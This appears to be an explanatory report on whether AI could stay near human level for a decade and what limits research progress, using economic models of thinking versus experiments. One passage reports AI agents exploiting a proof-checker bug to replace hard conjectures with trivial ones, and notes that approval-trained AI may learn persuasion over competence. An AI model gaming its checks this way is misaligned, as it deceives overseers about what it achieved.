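# A long period of human-level AI without superintelligence: whether it could last, and what would limit technological progress

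## What it would mean for AI to stay at human level

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to match humans at most kinds of mental work and then stay roughly at that level for a decade or more. Writers on advanced AI have more often treated human level as a point that machines would pass on the way to something greater, and some have expected them to pass it within months. If AI stayed at human level, firms and governments could run many machine scientists, engineers and clerks, but no single machine would think much better than a capable person. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a period could last and how quickly technology would advance during it. They disagree partly because people use terms loosely, especially "human-level" and "plateau".

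### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Human-level AI is another name for AGI. The paper defines "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it is not ASI because its skill covers a single domain.

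They deliberately set a high bar for superintelligence. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Even with only 10,000 experts, this is equivalent to 100,000 person-years of skilled work in about a year. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited time and tools could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task.

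A wide range of capability lies between these definitions. It includes expert-level systems, which match the best people across a broad set of tasks, and systems somewhat better than any living person. AI could therefore surpass every individual human and still be far from superintelligence. "Near human level" is best read as a band from the median adult to a little beyond the expert.

Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working together. This is usually called collective superintelligence, and it might arrive without any individual system becoming more intelligent, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. In this report, a plateau is a period of years in which the most capable *individual* systems stay near human level, whatever large teams of them can do. Genewein and colleagues think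 AI is unlikely to stop at or near human intelligence, but they qualify this as applying "at least" to collectives and organisations of AI systems, and they commit to less about individual systems.

### Uneven abilities

AI systems perform at different levels on different abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and comparing it on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result is a profile of ten percentile ranks rather than a single score. A system above the sample's median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, but one below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses a well-educated adult as the standard.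 On its tests, the models of 2025 had very uneven abilities, with strong knowledge but a weak ability to store long-term memories.

AI's abilities are still uneven at the end of 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the same model and five others fell short of the standard for a human employee on the everyday work of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI.

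Part of this gap comes from how people measure AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which the leading models averaged 65% on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The paper points out that standard benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that their designers often calibrate them against earlier AI rather than people. Some developers also train their models specifically to do well on these benchmarks. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a system can do a job.

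"Human-level AI" is therefore an idealisation. A system reaches the standard only when its weaker abilities do, and by then its stronger ones are far above it. Genewein and colleagues likewise conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. A system's level also depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues want to test a model together with its built-in tools, and they concede that the same model would then count as more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. Finished systems could therefore keep improving even if the underlying models plateaued.

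### Why machines might not stop there

The classic argument against any plateau comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better ones. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

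Good began with a machine already far more intelligent than humans. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers includes the earlier stages, dividing progress into three steps: AI at least as intelligent as the average human; "AI+", more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and "AI++", as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A plateau at human level means that progress stalls around AI+ or before it.

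His case for getting from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. He calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but is not obviously extendible. Copying a human brain into software is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point, improving the method only makes the copy more faithful to the original. Machine learning looks extendible because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's systems are all built with machine learning, so this part of his argument applies directly to them.

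From AI+ onward, Chalmers's argument relies on a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption and shows how it might fail. For example, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. The machines would keep improving forever, but the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches only about 1.21, so they would never be more than about a fifth better than the system they started from.

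Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean "within decades". He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, but his argument doesn't need it. A plateau of ten or twenty years is therefore compatible with his conclusion.

### Three kinds of plateau

The argument can fail, or its conclusion can take a long time to come true, in quite different ways, and people call all of them a "plateau".

Individual systems might stop improving at human level. Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are as intelligent as any system can be, that we occupy a local maximum, with better minds possible but no easy path to them from minds like ours, or that our capacity to create intelligence runs out at human level. He finds none of these very plausible in advance. That would be hard to dispute if human level were an arbitrary point on the scale, but human-level minds are designing these systems, and they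 might find it hardest to go beyond something like themselves. A halt is therefore worth taking seriously, though there is little reason to expect it.

AI might instead keep improving slowly. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes a messy period of years, if not decades, when AI is just above human ability. Its account of what AI can do is out of date, but its reasons for expecting slow progress are less dated. Training a leading model takes a lot of time and hardware, however clever the researchers are. AI research mixes routine work with deep problems, and each further gain in intelligence may be harder to achieve than the last. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive at AI development as people are, or a thousand times. By DeepMind's definitions, most of this period would come before superintelligence,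 because they set such a high bar for it.

The remaining possibility is that a law or treaty stops people from going further, even though they know how or could soon find out. Chalmers also allows for this, since his conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, whether a disaster, a lack of interest, or active prevention. He adds that the study of AI cannot by itself rule these out. Whether a prohibition would hold depends on politics and policing.

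A halt, a slow passage and an enforced limit could look identical for several years, because in each case one year's best systems would resemble the previous year's. The three scenarios differ in what would end the period.

### Stable, or merely long

In the study of dynamical systems, a state is stable if the system returns to it after a disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable because it rolls back when pushed. A marble held on a slope by a wedge may sit still for just as long, but it stays only until the wedge gives way, so we cannot judge whether a state is stable only by how long it lasts.

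This definition needs one adjustment for AI. Capability rarely falls, because engineers keep a better design once they have it, but the rate of improvement can return to its earlier level. A plateau is therefore stable if, after some push (a new training method, a surge of spending, a laboratory that breaks the rules), improvement dies away again and the best systems settle close to where they were. In Chalmers's halving series, for example, a 10% push leads to ever smaller gains, and capability levels off slightly higher than before.

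By this test, a halt at a true ceiling is stable, because every push meets the same ceiling. A halt at a local maximum is stable only against small pushes, since a sufficiently different method could carry AI past it. A slow passage through human level is not stable, because AI is still improving, and it lasts long only if the pace is low. An enforced limit is stable if every breach brings a response that restores it, but unstable if it depends on every government and company continuing to comply, because a single breach could then end it.

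### A world of human-level minds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out in detail what a civilisation of human-level machine minds might be like. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. The resulting "em" (short for emulation) has the habits and skills of the person scanned. Its owner can copy it a million times and run it at almost any speed, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed; 1,000 times human speed is typical. But nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it beyond a few tweaks, so the minds stay human.

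Hanson's em economy is the most fully worked-out human-level world in the literature, but he expects it to last only a year or two of calendar time, well short of a decade. He expects the economy to double in size every few weeks during that period. Asked what comes next, he said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that "something else may happen, I know not what". An em running at the typical speed would experience that year or two as one or two thousand years.

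Hanson's reason for expecting minds to stay at human level does not apply to present AI, because it depends on brain emulation, which Chalmers singled out as hard to extend beyond human level. Hanson also supposed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human level when brain emulations arrived. Machine learning has since produced systems like Fable 5.2, while nobody has emulated a human brain, so anyone who expects a long plateau now needs a different reason.

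Hanson's observation about growth does carry over. In his account, the speed at which ems (emulated human brains) think does not by itself make the economy grow much faster. He bases his estimate of the economy's doubling time partly on how long factories need to duplicate their own mass, and the machinery does not run a thousand times faster even if the minds do.

### Two linked questions

Could individual AI systems stay near human level for a decade or more, even though their owners can copy them, speed them up and use them for AI research? And how fast would technology advance in the meantime if research mostly lacks experiments rather than thought? "Experiments" here covers laboratories, clinical trials, prototypes, computing power for test runs, and time spent waiting.

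What limits technological progress also affects how long AI stays at human level, because AI progress depends on research too. AI researchers test their ideas by training and evaluating models, which takes computing power and time. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. If a shortage of experiments holds back medicine and engineering, a similar shortage may hold back AI and prolong the plateau. If reasoning can largely replace experiments, technology will advance faster, but so will the research that would take AI past human level.

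This makes it hard for AI to stay at human level for long while every other field progresses very rapidly. For that to happen, a shortage of experiments would have to limit AI research more than other fields, or AI research would have to reach a limit that other fields do not share. A law could also produce this outcome if it stopped work on more capable AI but let existing systems work on everything else.

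## How thinking and experiments combine in research

How much a shortage of experiments slows research depends on how much of the work is thinking and how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists and computer scientists have simple formulas for both, which are crude but can be used to estimate how much of a bottleneck experiments are. People who disagree about AI's effect on research often accept the same formula but put different values into it.

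### Time saved on a single project

Suppose a project takes ten years, with six years of thinking (reading, designing, coding, analysing results) and four of experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the thinking takes 0.6 years, but the experiments still take four. The project then takes 4.6 years, which is 2.2 times as fast. If AI does the thinking a hundred times as fast, the project takes 4.06 years. Even if the thinking were instant, the experiments would still take four years, so faster thinking can't make the project more than 2.5 times as fast.

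More generally, if thinking takes up a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, this approaches a limit of 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about adding processors to a computer. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be split among them.

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to whole fields. He supposes that insight and routine mental work make up 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which limits the speedup to 10 times. For commercial aviation he supposes 30%, which limits it to about 1.4 times, because engineers must also build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. Both shares are guesses, and a small change in the share matters far more for mathematics. Raising aviation's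 share from 30% to 40% raises its limit only from 1.4 to 1.7 times, while raising mathematics' share from 90% to 99% raises its limit from 10 to 100 times.

The formula also treats thinking and experiments as if they never overlapped. In practice, a biologist reads and plans while the cultures grow. Speeding up that thinking saves no time, so f should count only the thinking that the rest of the work has to wait for.

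Amdahl's law describes how quickly a fixed job can be finished. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to AI agents, contrasts it with Gustafson's 1988 rule that people who get more processors can take on more work in the same time. A laboratory with plenty of AI might likewise run ten projects at once instead of finishing one early. More drugs would then reach patients each year, though no single drug would reach them sooner. But each project needs its own experiments, so the laboratory's output also depends on how many experiments it can run.

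### When thinking is plentiful and experiments are not

Economists usually describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity function:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, L is cognitive labour, K is experimental resources, α is the weight given to thinking, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is close to zero, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, and extra thinking without extra experiments is useless. If σ is very large, thinking can replace experiments almost freely. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) uses the same function for an economy in which AI grows as fast as computing but physical capital does not.

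We can model a shortage of experiments by starting L and K at 1, so that Y also starts at 1, and then increasing L while K stays fixed. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows (with ρ = −1 it is 1/L), leaving only the term for experiments, so Y cannot rise above (1 − α)^(1/ρ). The table shows the pace of progress for α = 0.5.

| σ | ρ | Twice the thinking | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
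|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 1.37 | 3.3 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the same ceilings in an analysis of AI research. At σ = 1, the function becomes √(L × K), which has no ceiling. A hundred times as much thinking then gives ten times the progress. When σ is above 1, progress rises even faster, and research could in principle continue without experiments.

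With a hundred times as much thinking, research would go 6 times as fast as it originally did if σ is 0.83, and 10 times as fast if σ is 1. A σ of 0.83 puts a ceiling on the pace of research and a σ of 1 does not, but the difference becomes enormous only when thinking grows by a factor of many thousands. The exact value of σ therefore matters less in a world with a modest supply of human-level AI than in one with billions of copies.

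Amdahl's law is a special case of this function. Setting ρ = −1, K = 1, α = f and L = s gives exactly the elapsed-time formula, so a project whose steps must follow one another behaves as though σ were 0.5. The ceiling also depends on α. At σ = 0.5, a field can speed up by at most a factor of 10 if thinking has a weight of 0.9, and by at most a factor of 2 if the weight is 0.5.

These limits cap how fast research can move, but technology can still go as far as it would have otherwise. If research can at most double its pace, forty years of progress will still take at least twenty.

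Most published values of σ describe how well machinery replaces workers across the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a survey of this literature that argues for an average of 0.3, and recent studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. These values, all below 1, would mean low ceilings, but estimates for the whole economy are a doubtful guide to research. For AI research itself, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far computing power and cognitive labour can replace each other.

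### Weak links

"Thinking" and "experiments" each cover many separate tasks. To develop a cancer drug, researchers find a mutation to target, work out the shape and behaviour of the protein involved, look for a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, then animals, then people. Economists call such tasks weak links when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Every task is then essential, and even unlimited output on some tasks leaves total output limited by the others. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had excellent engines and software but broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal, an O-ring, failed in the cold.

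Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a weak-link model of research. People can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. AI can raise the pace of progress by taking over more tasks or by getting better at the tasks it already does. How much either helps depends on the strength of the bottlenecks, again measured by ρ (θ in his notation).

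Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones had earlier estimated this number for hundreds of scientific and technological fields from differences in the people who worked on each project. Their estimates were below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. At −1, the pace of progress is a harmonic average of productivity across the tasks, which stays close to the lowest values. In a talk (San Francisco Fed, *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026), Jones imagined cancer researchers becoming infinitely productive at half of their tasks and staying at 1 on the rest. Their overall productivity would be only 2, the harmonic average of 1 and infinity, because the unimproved tasks would hold it back.

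His laboratories can move a fixed budget between tasks, whereas the table above assumes that nobody can buy more experiments, and this makes a large difference. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than people's pay. Suppose everything this third pays for becomes infinitely productive, while people keep all their current tasks. With ρ = −1, the tasks covered by that third had accounted for a third of what held research back, so research becomes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the freed third of its budget on people, which buys 1.5 times as much human work. Together, the two gains make research 2.25 times as fast.

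The same arithmetic applies to his other cases. In each, the result is one divided by the square of the share of the original budget that went on tasks AI has not perfected.

| What AI does perfectly | Budget share of the other tasks | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of the machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of those and a quarter of the human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
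| All of those and 90% of the human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The range of tasks that AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. Benjamin Jones calculates that to speed up progress tenfold, AI must take over at least about half of the tasks people now do, however capable it is. If it does 60% of those tasks, machines must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80%, ten times is enough. But if machines took over every task and were no better than today's, he finds that progress would speed up by only 2.25 times, assuming that they already do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending.

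The 225-fold speed-up is less relevant to a world short of experiments, because it requires every telescope, centrifuge and particle accelerator to become infinitely productive too. Suppose half of the non-labour budget, a sixth of the total, goes on equipment that AI cannot improve. The remaining tasks then account for 7/30 of the original budget (1/6 + 1/15), and the speed-up falls from 225 times to about 18. If money also cannot buy more of what remains, as with time spent waiting for patients to recover, the squaring no longer applies and the speed-up is only about 4 times.

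Benjamin Jones argues that weak links have already limited research in the past. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not seem to be improving their understanding of the economy many times faster than they used to. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye almost without limit, but astronomers still struggle to understand dark matter. Jones admits in his San Francisco Fed talk that progress in economics is hard to measure. Alternatively, the tools could have made researchers far more productive without visibly speeding up progress, if the remaining questions were getting harder at the same time.

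Some of the links in these examples are mental. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Human-level AI could make those decisions. It would remove most of the weak links in economics or mathematics, but leave the physical ones in medicine and engineering.

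### Ideas get harder to find

These are all initial speed-ups. Over time, research problems also get harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by comparing a technology's rate of improvement with the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

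In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues assume that chip density grew at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Since research effort rose 18-fold, progress per researcher fell by 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. The 18-fold figure depends on which companies' research they count, and their industry-wide alternatives range from 8-fold to 26-fold. They found the same pattern in corn, where research effort on better seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yields grew at a fairly stable rate. They also found that research productivity in the United States economy as a whole has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

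A one-off boost from AI would therefore fade. If AI multiplied effective research on chips by 18 overnight, and effort then stayed at that level, chip density would at first grow 18 times as fast. But if each further doubling became harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues found, the pace would return to its original level after about 14 years. By then chips would have made the progress that would otherwise have taken about 43 years, an average speed-up of about 3 times. This ignores any physical limit on the size of transistors. When the technology being studied is AI itself, better AI adds to the research effort, and the returns to research effort, r, measure whether that is enough to offset the growing difficulty.

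The number of "researchers" in these figures is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so money for laboratories and equipment counts as though it had hired people. We therefore cannot tell from the decline in research productivity whether thinking or experiments became scarcer. Each new advance may need a more expensive machine, or it may need a larger team to master what others already know. AI would help much more with the second problem.

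Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas are running short. They find that American firms get more patents per unit of research input than before, and that a firm's patents are still associated with its productivity growth about as strongly as they were four decades ago. But firms' growth after allowing for their patents has fallen. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces a constant percentage improvement, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentage improvement matters more to the speed of technological progress than the number of patents does. Causes outside research might explain firms' slower growth, but it is hard to see how they would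 explain why each doubling of chip density takes more effort.

### Where the formulas mislead

The shares in these formulas describe research as people organise it now, when skilled thinking is expensive. If that thinking were almost free, laboratories would work differently. A laboratory might do the equivalent of a year of analysis to avoid a week at the bench, which nobody would pay for today. Duraisamy acknowledges that the shares could shift once AI passes some threshold, and that the speed-up could then be larger than his figures.

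In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages: choosing a question, generating ideas, designing a solution and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the four stages together, so doubling any one of them doubles the total, however productive that stage already is. In Benjamin Jones's model, by contrast, improving only one stage soon stops helping.

The right model depends on how better thinking affects the experiments. If better design doubles the chance that a drug passes its trials, the same number of trials yields twice as many drugs, so multiplying thinking by experiments is right. If AI only adds to the queue of candidates waiting for a trial, the weak-link model is closer. Both can happen in the same field. Agrawal and colleagues themselves expect that experiments and clinical trials could limit overall productivity for a long time, and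 that laboratories will need new skills and workflows before they see large gains.

Reorganising work also changes how much automation helps. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, where output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, so adding up the savings task by task misses part of the gain. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that the arrangement of steps matters as well as their number. Two laboratories in which AI can do half the steps could gain quite different amounts if those steps are consecutive in one and scattered in the other.

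The elasticity can change too. Jones and Tonetti note that their σ applies while the division of tasks between people and machines stays fixed. Once firms can hand more tasks to machines, capital replaces labour more easily than σ implies. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity through 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at their historical rate.

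Forethought draws on a similar hypothesis, that a sudden increase in labour runs into bottlenecks at first, but σ rises towards 1 as people invent methods that use the extra labour. Human organisations take years or decades to do this, and Forethought suggests that fast AI might need only days or weeks. That is plausible for work done entirely on computers. But a new way of running a chemistry laboratory or a clinical trial has to be tested too, and those tests can't go faster than the chemical reactions or the patients' responses.

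Another difficulty is that, according to Forethought, economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. In the first table, doubling the thinking makes progress 1.33 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast at σ = 1, a difference that noisy data on output could easily hide. A millionfold increase in thinking makes progress twice as fast at σ = 0.5 and 1,000 times as fast at σ = 1. Nobody has observed a field of research with a millionfold increase in thinking and no increase in experiments, so both the ceilings and the claim that there is no ceiling are extrapolations.

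Forethought also objects that these estimates reflect the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. This objection is somewhat weaker during a plateau, because most of the extra thinking comes from more workers and faster ones. However, adding workers may lead to duplicated work when they research in parallel.

Finally, experimental resources (K) can grow. Doubling both inputs in the constant-elasticity function doubles the pace of progress, and doubling K doubles the ceiling on that pace. A society with abundant AI would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, instruments and data centres, and AI could help design them and make each experiment cheaper. Once a field has reached its ceiling, its pace rises only as fast as K does. If its problems also get harder as quickly as they have in chip development, K must grow by about 7% a year just to keep progress steady.

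## What could hold AI near human level

A shortage of experiments slows research whether AI is far below human ability or far above it. For AI to stay near human level for a decade, something must either slow progress specifically at that level or cause a general slowdown that happens to come when AI is near it. Most of the proposed causes come from how people build AI or what it costs, and one is a decision to stop.

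### The coincidence objection

Biology limited how intelligent humans became. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain runs on about 20 watts, and neurons carry signals far more slowly than wires do. Data centres have none of these limits, so it would be a coincidence if AI progress stopped at human level.

Progress would also have to stall while AI is between the level of an average adult and that of the best expert. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends: chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that pace, AI might cross the range from average adult to best expert in a few years.

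The usual reason given for why AI might stall near human level, rather than at some other level, is that people are involved at every stage of building it. They wrote most of the text it learns from, judge many of its answers, and until recently did nearly all the research. If more intelligent beings had built AI in the same way, it might have stalled at a higher level.

We can partly test this reply. If human text limits AI, a system that learns without it should pass human level easily. If human judgement is the limit, AI should surpass humans wherever a machine can check the answers.

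### Learning from human text and concepts

Language models first learn to predict text, nearly all of it written by people. Genewein and colleagues note that models are growing faster than the supply of useful new text, which by one estimate could run short this decade. Developers cannot make up the shortage by training each model on the unfiltered output of the last, because performance then levels off and can get worse.

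A shortage of text would slow AI at whatever level it had reached. Training AI to imitate people could become much less productive around human level in particular, because what people know is written down many times in many ways, which makes it much easier to learn than what they don't know. Imitation could still take AI past that level. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, for example, a model has to anticipate how the experiment came out, which the scientists did not know when they designed it. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore need more knowledge than the writers had.

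Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper limit, the "abstraction barrier", which their coauthor Alexander Lerchner proposed. People formed concepts such as force by dealing with the physical world, and then put them into words and equations. A model trained on those words and equations can recombine the concepts, but it may be unable to form new ones that are equally fundamental. Lerchner argues that forming such concepts takes an agent with experience of the world, not computation alone.

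They illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right that the model would fail, but so would a person who had only those texts. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and they needed telescopes, electrical experiments and precise measurements of light. The model in the thought experiment has none of these observations, so if it failed, we could not tell whether it lacked the ability to form concepts or just the evidence. A fairer version would also give the model centuries of observations and let it request new ones. Nobody can run either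 version properly, because people wrote far too little before Newton to train a modern model.

Recent AI results rule out the simplest form of the barrier, in which a model can only repeat what people already know. Genewein and colleagues list several examples, including AI proofs of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. But people had already stated these problems using existing concepts, so an AI could solve them without inventing a new concept like force. Very few human scientists have invented such a concept either, so an AI limited by this barrier could still be as good as most experts, or better.

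Genewein and colleagues think the barrier, if it exists, could cap any single AI at about human level while large groups of AIs went further. AI might get past the barrier by forming concepts directly from sensor data and testing them against the world. An AI could propose a new physical law in seconds, but the speed of chemical reactions and heavy machinery would limit how quickly it could confirm one. AI would then become more intelligent only about as fast as experimental science advances.

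### Grading work better than one's own

Developers also train AI by trial and error. The system attempts a task, the attempt gets a score, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. This requires a reliable score. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of a reliable way to score general, superhuman ability the "evaluation problem", and they think it could stall AI progress or send it in the wrong direction.

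In one reported experiment, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, though some reported the cheating and eventually staged a boycott. Software checked every proof, so the limits of human checking did not cause the failure. The scoring failed once the problems were too hard for the agents to solve honestly, and a system that is still improving most needs good scores on such problems.

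Human graders would find AI's work particularly hard to judge near human level, though the limit is not sharp. Checking work is often easier than doing it. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof she could never have found. People can therefore train AI to do somewhat better than they can. Business strategies and choices of research programme are much harder to judge, because a brilliant plan and a merely persuasive one may look alike for years. An AI trained on people's approval of such plans may get better at persuading them without getting better at planning.

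The evaluation problem would limit AI less in mathematics and programming, where machines can check much of the work. AI could therefore become far better than people in these fields but remain near human level at tasks that depend on judgement. These weaker abilities would keep it at human level overall.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could write its own tests, with one system setting problems for another or systems competing in zero-sum contests. They also consider testing AI on an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. Such a test is harder to cheat, but success is rare and takes a long time to recognise, so training would have to wait for experiments.

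### Tasks with little room for improvement

People may already be close to the best possible performance at many tasks. Noahpinion, an economics blog, collects several versions of this idea. The AI researcher François Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder: once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance causes a high "irreducible error" in many real-world tasks, and that trained people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events.

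This is the only technical limit that no invention could remove. If small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin a forecast, a better forecaster can't help beyond a certain date. But the limit applies only to some tasks. Chess, Go and mathematics left plenty of room to improve on the best humans, and drug design may too. Chollet himself accepts that clever people have not quite reached the optimum and that machines will have greater speed and memory. AI might therefore approach a ceiling at forecasting elections while continuing to improve at designing AI.

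### Two tests

Self-play lets a system learn a game without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked several moves ahead to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the next search stronger. AlphaZero repeated this loop until it was far better than any human player.

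In 2017, DeepMind also compared a Go program trained to imitate expert players with one that learned only from games against itself. The imitator was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program could beat it within a day of training. Human level was not a special obstacle for the program that didn't learn from humans. This supports the coincidence objection, but it also fits the reply, because self-play used neither human text nor human graders.

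Go is unusually suited to this method because a computer can play millions of games cheaply and determine exactly who won each one. A company cannot replay a merger a million times. Today's general-purpose models do not learn in the same way, even in a game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience.

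The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader test that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the record score among models that did not reason at length before answering rose by 6 points a year, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. The record has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. If AI were slowing down as it approached human level, we would expect the yearly gains to shrink.

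Epoch fitted the newer trend to 13 record-setting models released up to June 2026. The trend predicts a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, released that week, scored 174, close to the top of the interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is just one data point. They also report that Epoch changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of stronger models by only about a point on average.

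A decade-long plateau would be a sharp break from this trend. For the index to rise by only 14 points in ten years, its growth would have to fall by 90%, to 1.4 points a year. Even a return to the older rate would add 60 points in a decade, more than the 48-point gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2.

The index provides little evidence about the evaluation problem, because benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. Reasoning models improve largely through practice on problems with checkable answers. The faster growth since 2024 may therefore show that imitation had been holding AI back, and that developers overcame this limit for problems of this kind. Hong found that even the models at the top of the index still fall short at everyday work.

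A pause in the index is also hard to interpret while it is happening. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024 by about a third of a point. Within a year the record was rising faster than ever, though it would have been reasonable to suspect a plateau that winter.

### Money, chips and energy

Shortages of money, chips or electricity would slow AI at any level. They could still hold it near human level for a long time, because it is near that level now and spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. If the world spent $500 billion a year on AI computing and that amount grew 2.5-fold every year, it would exceed the current output of the world economy, roughly $100 trillion a year, within six years.

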